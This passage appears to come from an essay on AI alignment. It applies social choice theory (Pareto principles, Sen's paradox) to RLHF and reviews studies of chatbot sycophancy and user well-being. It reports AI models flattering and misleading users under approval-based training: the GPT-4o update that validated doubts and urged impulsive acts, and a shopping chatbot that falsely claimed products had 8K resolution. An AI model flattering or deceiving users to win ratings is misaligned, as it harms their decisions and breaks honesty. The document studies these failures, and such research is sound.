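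Even a well-founded shared belief can mislead if people know different things. In another of Mongin's examples, 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each person whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who draws a black ball thinks the other person probably did too, so she says "even". Someone who draws a white ball thinks it is probably the only one, so she says "odd". If both say "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white balls and that their shared belief is wrong, because the number is even.

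*Bayesian social aggregation (2024)* similarly objects that the restricted condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. If the two people in Mongin's example told each other their answers, both would realise that the number was even. Annotators who work alone cannot share information in this way.

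### Preferences about other people

Well-informed people may also prefer something that is worse for them because they care about others. Suppose ten colleagues win a prize and all would rather give it to a hospital than split it among themselves. On most accounts of well-being, each may be better off with a share. Weak Pareto over preferences, applied to the colleagues, favours the gift, while the well-being version favours splitting the prize. If the principles are applied to the patients as well, the conflict disappears, because the patients are better off with the gift and so splitting the prize is no longer better for everyone.

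Unanimous preference and well-being can disagree when people are spiteful. Suppose two people each value an outcome at their own well-being minus twice the other's. If both have 4 units of well-being with a and 5 with b, each values a at 4 − 8 = −4 and b at 5 − 10 = −5. Both prefer a, although both are worse off with it. Benevolence does not cause this kind of disagreement. If everyone affected by a choice is better off with b, and they care only about how well they and others do and never count anyone's gain as bad, they will all prefer b.

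Preferences about other people's private lives also produce Amartya Sen's liberal paradox. Sen proved that no rule for choosing between options can always respect unanimous preferences and give each of at least two people the final say on a private matter. His example concerns two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
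|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose Prude and Lewd each decide whether to read a book themselves. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, because Prude wants to protect Lewd from the book and Lewd enjoys the thought of shocking Prude. Weak Pareto over preferences therefore ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", which completes a cycle.

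The Pareto principle over well-being can avoid the cycle. Suppose that reading the book is good for Lewd and bad for Prude, and that neither is affected by what the other reads. Both are then better off if Lewd reads it than if Prude does, though both prefer the reverse. Strong Pareto over well-being ranks "Lewd reads it" first, "nobody reads it" second and "Prude reads it" third, which is consistent with each person's right to decide for himself.

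Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to RLHF. Two annotators compare three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that its agenda is too complicated for either label (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. In the published example, B decides both between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, which produces B's own ranking and no contradiction. A contradiction arises if A decides between 1 and 2 while B decides between 2 and 3. Statement 1 then ranks above 2, and 2 above 3, but both annotators prefer 3 to 1.

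Mishra concludes that a democratic form of RLHF can't respect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator, and recommends aligning models with narrower groups. Sen's theorem shows that a developer can't always give more than one annotator the final say on a private matter and also satisfy weak Pareto over preferences. But ordinary training gives no annotator the final say on anything, and a question such as whether a party is fascist is hardly private. A developer can let each user decide whether a chatbot may swear in their own conversations. This conflicts with weak Pareto only if users also care how the chatbot talks to other people.

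### Preferences that the system has shaped

A system that people use every day can change what they prefer. Suppose a companion chatbot can either keep users talking (option a) or encourage them to see their friends (option b). At first, every user prefers b. After a year under option a, they have lost touch with their friends and all prefer a. Weak Pareto over preferences ranks b above a if the developer collects preferences at the start, but reverses that ranking if the developer collects them after the year. If every user was better off with b all along, weak Pareto over well-being ranks b above a at both times.

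Some preference changes are unproblematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences also change because they learn something, reflect on their values or deliberately take up a new way of life. A developer can deal with learning by asking what people would want if they were better informed. But someone who has adapted to an addictive or oppressive environment may already have her facts right, so more information might not bring back her earlier preference. A developer who averaged her preferences over time would have to decide how much weight to give each period of her life.

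Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that targets people's current preferences may also change those preferences in undesirable ways. In the example, users would eventually report that a chatbot that keeps them talking is a success.

The well-being version of the Pareto principle doesn't settle every such case either. If well-being consists in satisfying desires, the year with the chatbot may have changed what is good for the users as well as what they want. Hedonists and objective list theorists can more easily say that the users have lost something. A developer who wants to tell healthy changes from harmful ones needs a standard other than the users' preferences.

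### How much weight unanimous preference deserves

One argument for following a unanimous preference is that doing so respects people's autonomy. Cibinel considers this argument strongest when people all have the same evidence, know what is good for themselves, and have reasonable, self-interested preferences. Overriding their preference in that case means rejecting the risks they have chosen to take with their own lives. The argument doesn't assume that people get what is best for them. It resembles Broome's democratic principle, which is about who should decide.

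Respect for autonomy is a reason to let users choose how a chatbot treats them, but it is a weaker reason to train on annotators' labels, because annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions. If they all prefer a blunt medical answer, following their preference does not respect the autonomy of a patient who wanted a gentle one.

Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that preferences are good evidence of well-being when people pursue their own interests and judge them reasonably well. In those cases, economists can rely on preferences without settling what well-being is. Hausman uses platitudes, such as "illness makes people worse off", to identify these cases.

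Hersch replies that platitudes can equally support other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys, and don't show which to trust when measures disagree. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, adds that defenders of this view have yet to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence, or the best available.

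How much unanimity adds to this evidence depends on why people agree. Suppose ten people all prefer a to b, and each prefers the option that is better for her 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that, before we learn their preferences, a and b are equally likely to be better for each person.

| Situation | Chance that a is better for all ten |
|---|---|
| What is good for one person is unrelated to what is good for another, and errors are independent | 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% |
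| The same response is better for everyone, and errors are independent | About 99.9999% |
| The same response is better for everyone, and they are all right or all wrong together | 80% |

Unanimous preference is strong evidence of what is better for people when they share an interest and judge it independently. If ten people all got the same false belief from the same website, their ten labels provide no more evidence than one.

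*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the view that well-being consists in satisfying informed preferences. If so, informed preferences can't conflict with well-being, but annotators' actual preferences still can. *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli 2022) gives a qualified defence of relying on preferences, whether they constitute well-being or are only evidence of it. It also reports the objection that what counts as "informed" depends on prior assumptions about what is good for people.

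Mongin would keep a Pareto principle over preferences only if it also took people's reasons into account. This has a practical advantage, because a developer can ask annotators to explain their choices and would then discover that Nora and Sam disagree about the match. But people's explanations may be incomplete, and the urn example shows that even agreement on beliefs and values isn't always enough. Broome instead rejects the preference version as a principle about what is good and keeps the well-being version. This resolves all the conflicts in this section in principle, but the developer still has to find out what is good for people.

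Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a system with norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people affected, rather than with preferences. A good assistant, for example, respects a user's values even when they conflict with her immediate request, doesn't manipulate her, and may refuse to harm others. Suppose all the students in a class agree in September that a tutoring chatbot should make them attempt each problem first. On the night before a deadline, they would all prefer that it give them the answers. Weak Pareto over those preferences favours giving the answers, even though the norm they agreed on rules it out.

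This proposal is most attractive where preferences are unstable or concern other people, because a norm can protect people who had no part in the labelling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of annotators who don't notice certain kinds of discrimination. Such annotators might all approve of an answer that demeans someone else. A developer could give more weight to the people an answer might harm, or let copyright holders veto the copying of their work, even if most users would enjoy the result.

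People who negotiate norms still need evidence about well-being. The students might agree on a rule that teaches them nothing, or support the same rule because they have opposite beliefs about what it will do. Where people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms they would hypothetically agree on, but somebody has to predict what those norms would be.

These cases also show that the rule a developer uses to combine labels can differ from the standard for judging the result. A developer could adopt weak Pareto over well-being as the standard and still train on preferences, making exceptions where there is good evidence that a unanimous choice is bad for everyone. Collecting more preference comparisons can't provide that evidence, because they would only confirm what people prefer.

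## Evidence on whether people approve of the answers that benefit them

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded both what people thought of a chatbot's answers and what happened to those people afterwards, which makes it possible to check how closely approval matches benefit. Some found that people gave higher average ratings to a chatbot that helped them no more than the alternative, or that left them slightly worse off in some respect. None found a case in which everyone preferred the option that was worse for them, but the researchers generally weren't looking for one.

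### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

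Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version of GPT‑4o and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and in a later post it called the launch "the wrong call".

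OpenAI's account is good evidence that approval can push training in a direction the developer rejects. It is weaker evidence about well-being, because it includes no measurements of how users fared. It also doesn't suggest that users were unanimous, since a new version can win such a test with a modest majority.

### Judgement and decisions

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured ratings and effects on judgement in the same people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and then read a chatbot's reply. In another, 800 people discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a flattering chatbot, which treated their actions as justified, or a critical one, which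 treated those actions as unjustified. The table shows the average difference between the two groups on seven-point scales.

| Flattering minus critical | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |

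Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people to the version of the paper published in *Science*. Some participants believed a person had written the reply, but this belief did not significantly change how the reply affected their judgement.

These experiments compare approval with condemnation, so they don't show how much of each difference comes from the flattery. A neutral chatbot might have produced results somewhere in between. It is also unclear whether the flattered participants were worse off. Making amends may help a relationship, but much of the benefit goes to the other person in the dispute. That person would probably prefer the critical answer, so if "everyone" includes both people, the preference for flattery is probably not unanimous. If only the user counts, the relevant finding is that the user's judgement and intentions changed, which may or may not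 be bad for the user.

Benefit is easier to measure when a decision has a correct answer. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people each ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking to an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one.

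The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. It also raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. The more flattering version narrowed the gap less. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggested that they were less willing to use it again.

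Approval and benefit seem to be correlated here, although the accuracy gain comes from comparing the ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, and people can also converge on a worse decision. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as they like. This would explain why participants preferred flattery to condemnation in one set of experiments but disliked extra flattery in the other. If so, training on approval would tend to keep flattery near its present level rather than increase it indefinitely, though the GPT-4o update shows that such training can still produce more flattery than people like.

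### Mood and well-being over several weeks

Longer trials can distinguish how people feel after a conversation from how their lives are going. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups each had up to 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks.

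People who used the flattering chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful and felt better afterward than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people, and the kind of chatbot made no difference to their general emotional well-being.

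Flattery improved mood after each conversation, left general mood unchanged and slightly lowered social satisfaction. The drop in social satisfaction needs replication because the trial included that measure as an exploratory outcome, not a main one. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics on which flattery could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

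In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied companionship instead of flattery. They changed a model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", that is, more or less inclined to joke, express emotion and show a personal interest in the user. 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones, in points out of 100 or standard deviations (SD).

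| Measure | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging | +7.4 points |
| How likeable | +5.4 points |
| How helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

People liked the warmer versions more, but after four weeks they were no healthier emotionally or socially. The moderately warm version was more appealing than the warmest, which again suggests that people want only a limited amount of such behaviour. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, but this lead shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Labels from a single conversation would therefore overstate how much people keep liking the warmer versions.

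The average person was no worse off with a warm chatbot, so these results give no reason to think that weak Pareto over well-being would rank the colder versions higher. But the average difference could be zero even if some people gained and others lost.

Acting on an answer is another sign of approval. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group.

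The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including measures of mood, depression and anxiety, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to their starting points. At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. A rating that mainly reflected mood right after a conversation could therefore be lower after a discussion of a difficult problem, even if the discussion did no lasting harm.

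Participants judged the effect of the advice more accurately than one might expect from how often they followed it. When asked later whether the advice they followed had made them feel better, the two groups gave similar answers, which matched their similar well-being. Giving the model personal information about the user raised advice-following from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent and later well-being by 0.05, so here approval and benefit increased together. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so comparing the groups can't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one.

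Chatbots can also produce at least small lasting benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of the well-being app Flourish. Students with access to the app had slightly better trends in loneliness and belonging than students without it, with standardised effects of 0.03 and 0.04. The analysis included students who barely used the app, so the effect on regular users could be larger.

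### How ratings change with experience

People's ratings also depend on what they wanted beforehand. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. In two experiments with 944 people after exclusions, the AI got better ratings than the humans only from those who had chosen it. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally wanted a human.

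Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in a 28-day study of 981 people, but only when the conversations turned personal. They measured preferences and the quality of the experience, so a growing preference for AI could mean that people had discovered something useful or had begun to neglect something better. Either way, the labels may depend on when the developer collects them, as in the earlier companion chatbot example.

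Ratings can change even if the chatbot doesn't become better suited to the user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot every day for five days. Only some chatbots used personal information about the participant. How useful people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it changed more because of repeated use than because of personalisation.

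Ratings can also change when people find out how an answer worked out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give the user false beliefs or lead her to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

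Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was different when the transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened:

- If users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were still above average.
- If they had made judgements or taken actions that didn't reflect their own values, ratings were well below average.

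Some users, for example, sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The low ratings are partly a result of the method, which often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. The contrast is still plausible, because people can rate an answer lower once they recognise that it harmed them, whereas someone with a new false belief may think she has learned something. Waiting before asking for a rating would help more with regretted actions than with false beliefs.

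These ratings are also limited because users decide whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the response that the model scored highest, out of up to 32, did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers.

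### From averages to individuals

An average gap between ratings and outcomes shows that labels are an imperfect guide to well-being, but the two versions of weak Pareto conflict directly only if the gap exists for every individual.

The preferences in these studies were far from unanimous. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent. Some of the others preferred the neutral chatbot and some the challenging one, so weak Pareto over preferences doesn't require flattery to rank above either.

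It is harder to tell how many people were worse off. In the three-week trial, flattery lowered average social satisfaction by 0.19 points. Everyone may have lost 0.19 points, or the effect may have varied from person to person. If it followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about 65 per cent would have lost satisfaction and 35 per cent would have gained, with the same average. Each participant used only one kind of chatbot, so the trial could not show how satisfied any of them would have been with another.

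Even if we knew what share of people prefer a chatbot and what share are worse off with it, we wouldn't know how often preference and well-being conflict. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer the flattering chatbot and 65 per cent are worse off with it. The share who both prefer it and are worse off could be anything from 20 to 55 per cent, depending on whether it mostly harms the people who dislike it or the people who like it.

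Kirk and colleagues come closer to individual-level data because they followed each participant's ratings over four weeks. They measured "liking" by how likeable and engaging participants found the chatbot, and "wanting" by how sad participants felt when conversations ended.

| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% |
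| Liking rose, wanting fell | 13.8% |
| Liking fell, wanting rose | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the last pattern as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that using the warmer versions instead of the colder ones caused it in about one extra person out of every 23. For more than a third of participants, the two measures moved in opposite directions. A preference-based Pareto principle would therefore have to specify whether someone "prefers" the chatbot she enjoys more or the one she finds harder to leave. Neither is a measure of well-being, so the table doesn't show how many people preferred a chatbot that was bad for them.

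Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individuals who got worse. Between 6 and 8 per cent of participants developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold or had a clear increase in symptoms. The rates were similar for those who had discussed a problem and those who had discussed a hobby. This makes it less likely that the advice harmed a large group without the harm showing in the average. But the rates could also be similar if the advice harmed some people and kept about as many others from getting worse.

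Whether the two principles conflict also depends on how many people an answer affects. If it affects only the user, "everyone" means one person, and the principles conflict whenever she prefers an answer that is worse for her. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages are plausible examples, although their messages also affected other people. The principles are much less likely to conflict over which style of answer to use for all users, because some users will probably both prefer and benefit from the other style.

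A better test would give each person both chatbots for several weeks each, in random order, and record their preferences and well-being after each period. Repeating the comparison would help separate lasting individual differences from chance. One difficulty, suggested by the results of Shi and colleagues, is that using the first chatbot might change what a person wants from the second.

### What the outcome measures may leave out

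People might reasonably approve of something that the researchers didn't measure. Someone can enjoy a warm conversation as she might enjoy a film, without expecting it to make her less lonely a month later. This is a good explanation of the results of Kirk and colleagues, who found that the warmer versions were more pleasant and, on average, did not harm emotional or social health. If passing pleasure is part of well-being, as hedonists believe, the better mood after each conversation was itself a benefit, and a reward that ranked the warmer versions higher could be right.

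The study of flattery by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some support for this view. People who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, so many of them may have knowingly chosen comfort. But they had exchanged only a few messages with each chatbot and knew nothing about a possible effect on their social satisfaction.

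The argument is weaker when people misunderstand what they are getting. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Someone who thinks she is hearing an impartial opinion hasn't chosen reassurance over accuracy. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users could rate disempowering conversations highly because they want someone else to decide. That may be true of a user who is content to have delegated the decision, but it doesn't fit one who says she should have listened to her own intuition.

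Researchers could test this explanation by telling people about the measured effects and asking them to choose again. If people still preferred the flattering chatbot after learning that it might make their friendships less satisfying, that would be better evidence that they valued something the scale didn't measure. If most switched, their original ratings would look more like a mistake.

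## Reward signals built from well-being

To satisfy a Pareto principle over well-being, a developer needs evidence of what is good for people and a training method that doesn't reverse the ranking of two options when the evidence favors the same one for everyone. Researchers have proposed several sources of evidence, including written principles and ratings that people give once they know how things turned out, but none of these sources by itself ensures that training will preserve the ranking.

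### Why better labels are not enough

Even if an annotator could always tell which of two responses would be better for a given user, a linear reward trained on those comparisons could still rank a response below one that is worse for everyone, because the theorems about shared features hold whatever the labels mean. If the utilities in the six-response example are levels of well-being, every user is better off with c′ than with c, yet Bradley–Terry training still gives c the higher score. The same remedies also apply, so a developer could write unanimous benefits into the rule as constraints, as Ge and colleagues do with unanimous preferences.

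Knowing how much better a response is can help where comparisons fail. In the same example, two thirds of users have weights (1, 3) and the rest have (−1, 0), so average well-being is also a weighted sum of the features, with weights (1/3, 2). If the developer had a well-being score for every user and response, fitting a linear reward by least squares would recover these weights exactly. The score of c′ would then be higher than that of c by

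−ε/3 + 2 × ε/2 = 2ε/3.

This reward follows average well-being, so it satisfies weak and strong Pareto. This is no longer guaranteed if well-being isn't linear in the features, for example when everyone does best with a medium-length answer.

People also use rating scales differently. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that annotators' mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and that the share of their scores at either end of the five-point scale ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Suppose a harsh rater would give response a 2.5 and response b 2, while a generous rater would give them 4 and 3.5. If the harsh rater scores only a and the generous rater scores only b, then b scores one point higher, although both people do better with a.

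Someone who has followed one piece of advice can seldom go back and try the other, so the developer usually can't have both people score both responses. The next best option is to assign the responses to users at random. If every user is better off with a than with b, and each user's score rises with her well-being, then in a large enough sample the average score will be higher after a than after b. By choosing the response with the higher average, the developer respects a unanimous benefit even without knowing that it is unanimous.

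### Ratings that follow the consequences

Someone who rates advice as soon as she gets it has to predict how well it will work, and the adviser can influence her prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way round this, which they call hindsight simulation. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see all the product details, but the shopper had to ask for them. A shopper's utility was:

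- 0 if she bought nothing,
- −1 if her purchase lacked a feature she required,
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product with that feature, divided by the price she paid.

A larger language model played the shoppers and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the standard version, it judged the chatbot right after the shopping decision. In the hindsight version, it first received simulated information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement.

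Under the standard version, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Under the hindsight version, satisfaction and utility rose together.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

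| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings barely distinguish the chatbots. Yet people advised by the first one would have done better, on average, to buy nothing.

The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the products. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot isn't rewarded for raising false hopes, though it may learn to misjudge which products suit people. The honesty also seems to carry over to other tasks. On tests for made-up facts, the model's average score was 0.44 before the shopping training, 0.43 after the standard version and 0.50 after the hindsight version.

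The researchers gave participants their requirements, so the experiment shows that hindsight can correct false beliefs about products, but not that it helps people who want the wrong things. Liang and colleagues also expect that situations with long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. As with the herbal remedy, a simulation can reveal a harm only if somebody already knows about it.

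### Questionnaires and follow-ups

A developer would probably have to ask people how advice about a marriage or a career turned out. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue for this in their 2026 paper *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. They want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation. For larger studies, researchers could use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale or the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate models, and train on them only after checking that the measures worked.

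The main difficulty is that a single answer rarely changes a person's well-being much. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery lowered social satisfaction by 0.20 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size four times in five, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, takes about 390 people in each group. If the effects of two single answers differed by 0.01 standard deviations, detecting the difference would take about 157,000 people for each answer.

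Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, add that it is hard to attribute a change in someone's life to a model's behaviour, because so many other things affect it. It also matters when the change is measured. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI at first but gradually lost expertise. A survey after two weeks might have recorded only the gain in productivity.

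Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, which differ in cost:

- The cheapest is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user see another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these scores predict outcomes that matter.
- A second model could learn to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and so provide feedback at every turn.
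- The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by their later results, such as how much the user regrets her decision.

Potential-based shaping lets a developer add turn-by-turn predictions to the reward without changing the goal. Let Φ be the predicted outcome at each point in a conversation, and set it to zero at the end. After every turn, the developer adds the change in Φ to the reward. Over the whole conversation, these changes add up to minus the first prediction, which the model's replies can't affect. The best policy therefore stays the same, so shaping gives the model feedback sooner but can't correct a wrong goal.

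Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on social media and video sites, are a cautionary example. Denton and colleagues describe how the designers of these systems moved from maximising clicks to maximising "long-term value", but usually measured it by whether users kept coming back, which people also do when they can't stop using a product.

### Written principles as voters

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection.

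A person or a model can produce training labels for a principle by comparing responses on that principle alone. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter and represent it as a direction in feature space, based on the hypothesis that language models represent some high-level concepts roughly as directions. The assumption is reasonable for toxicity, which is largely a property of the text, but less plausible for "good for this user in the long run", which also depends on the user's health, friends and plans.

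Weak Pareto over principles differs from weak Pareto over people's well-being. Suppose a developer scores two answers for comfort and for long-term interest. Ana's well-being is the comfort score plus twice the long-term score, and Ben's is the comfort score plus three times the long-term score.

| Answer | Comfort | Long-term interest | Ana's well-being | Ben's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
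| a | 1 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

Ana and Ben are both better off with a, but the two principles rank a and b differently, so weak Pareto over principles doesn't constrain how the reward ranks them. A reward that counted comfort twice and long-term interest once would score a at 6 and b at 8. This reward would never reverse a ranking shared by both principles, yet here it ranks b higher, although b is worse for both people.

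The principles can also agree when people's interests conflict. Advice to skip breakfast might score higher on every principle because it is good for most people, but it could harm someone with diabetes. The developer can conclude that a higher score on every principle benefits everyone only if each person's well-being rises whenever all the scores rise. Even then, the developer needs a training method that preserves agreement among the principles, since Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexamples need only two principles.

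### Learning how much people gain or lose

When people's interests conflict, as they usually do somewhere, a developer needs to know how much each person gains or loses. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses and two equally large groups.

| Response | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Total | Nash product | Worst-off group |
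|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No response is better than another for both groups. The Nash product and the worst-off rule both rank the compromise, B, highest. But when a developer pools the labels, every response wins half its comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

A second comparison from each person helps to distinguish indifference from conflict, and noise from disagreement. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of annotators' preferences if utilities are linear in the features and some further conditions hold. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much people's utility gaps vary, so they can correct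 part of the error in ordinary training.

Without the linear model, finding the average utility gap between two responses can take more repeats. Let p be the chance that a person picks a over b. If she chooses with Bradley–Terry noise at a known level, her utility gap is

log(p/(1 − p)) = sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k.

The chance that she picks *a* k times in a row is pᵏ, so k comparisons are enough to estimate the term for k. Aiyer and Shao base one of their methods on this series and prove that the omitted part of the series shrinks exponentially as the number of repeated comparisons grows.

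In the earlier example, three people's utilities change by +3, −1 and −1 when a replaces b. The average change is 1/3 in favour of a, although b wins slightly more often. The series gives an average of −0.006 with one comparison per person and −0.010 with two. Both have the wrong sign because the first two terms depend only on the win rate. With three comparisons per person, the average is 0.004, which has the right sign, and more comparisons bring it closer to 1/3.

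Shirali and colleagues also show that unanimous labels can reveal total utility. Under Bradley–Terry noise, a person's odds of picking a are e raised to the power of her utility gap. If all three people label the pair independently, their odds multiply:

P(all pick a) / P(all pick b) = e³ × e⁻¹ × e⁻¹ = e.

The logarithm of this ratio is 1, which equals the total gain from a. The drawback is that all three labels agree only about 9 per cent of the time. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types of user, a loss that trains the policy directly can reliably find the best policy only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. The proof covers the class of losses they study. In an experiment with three simulated types who liked answers of different lengths, they drew labels until all three types agreed. The resulting reward model matched the order of average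 utility in 93.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 89.6 per cent for ordinary training.

Asking people to pick the best of three responses also reveals more than a single pairwise choice. If people in the example with A, B and C choose according to the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula, about 34.6 per cent would pick A, the same share would pick C, and about 30.7 per cent would pick B, whereas indifferent people would pick each a third of the time. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers need preferences among three responses when they don't know which group each annotator belongs to. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices identify essentially the whole distribution of latent utilities.

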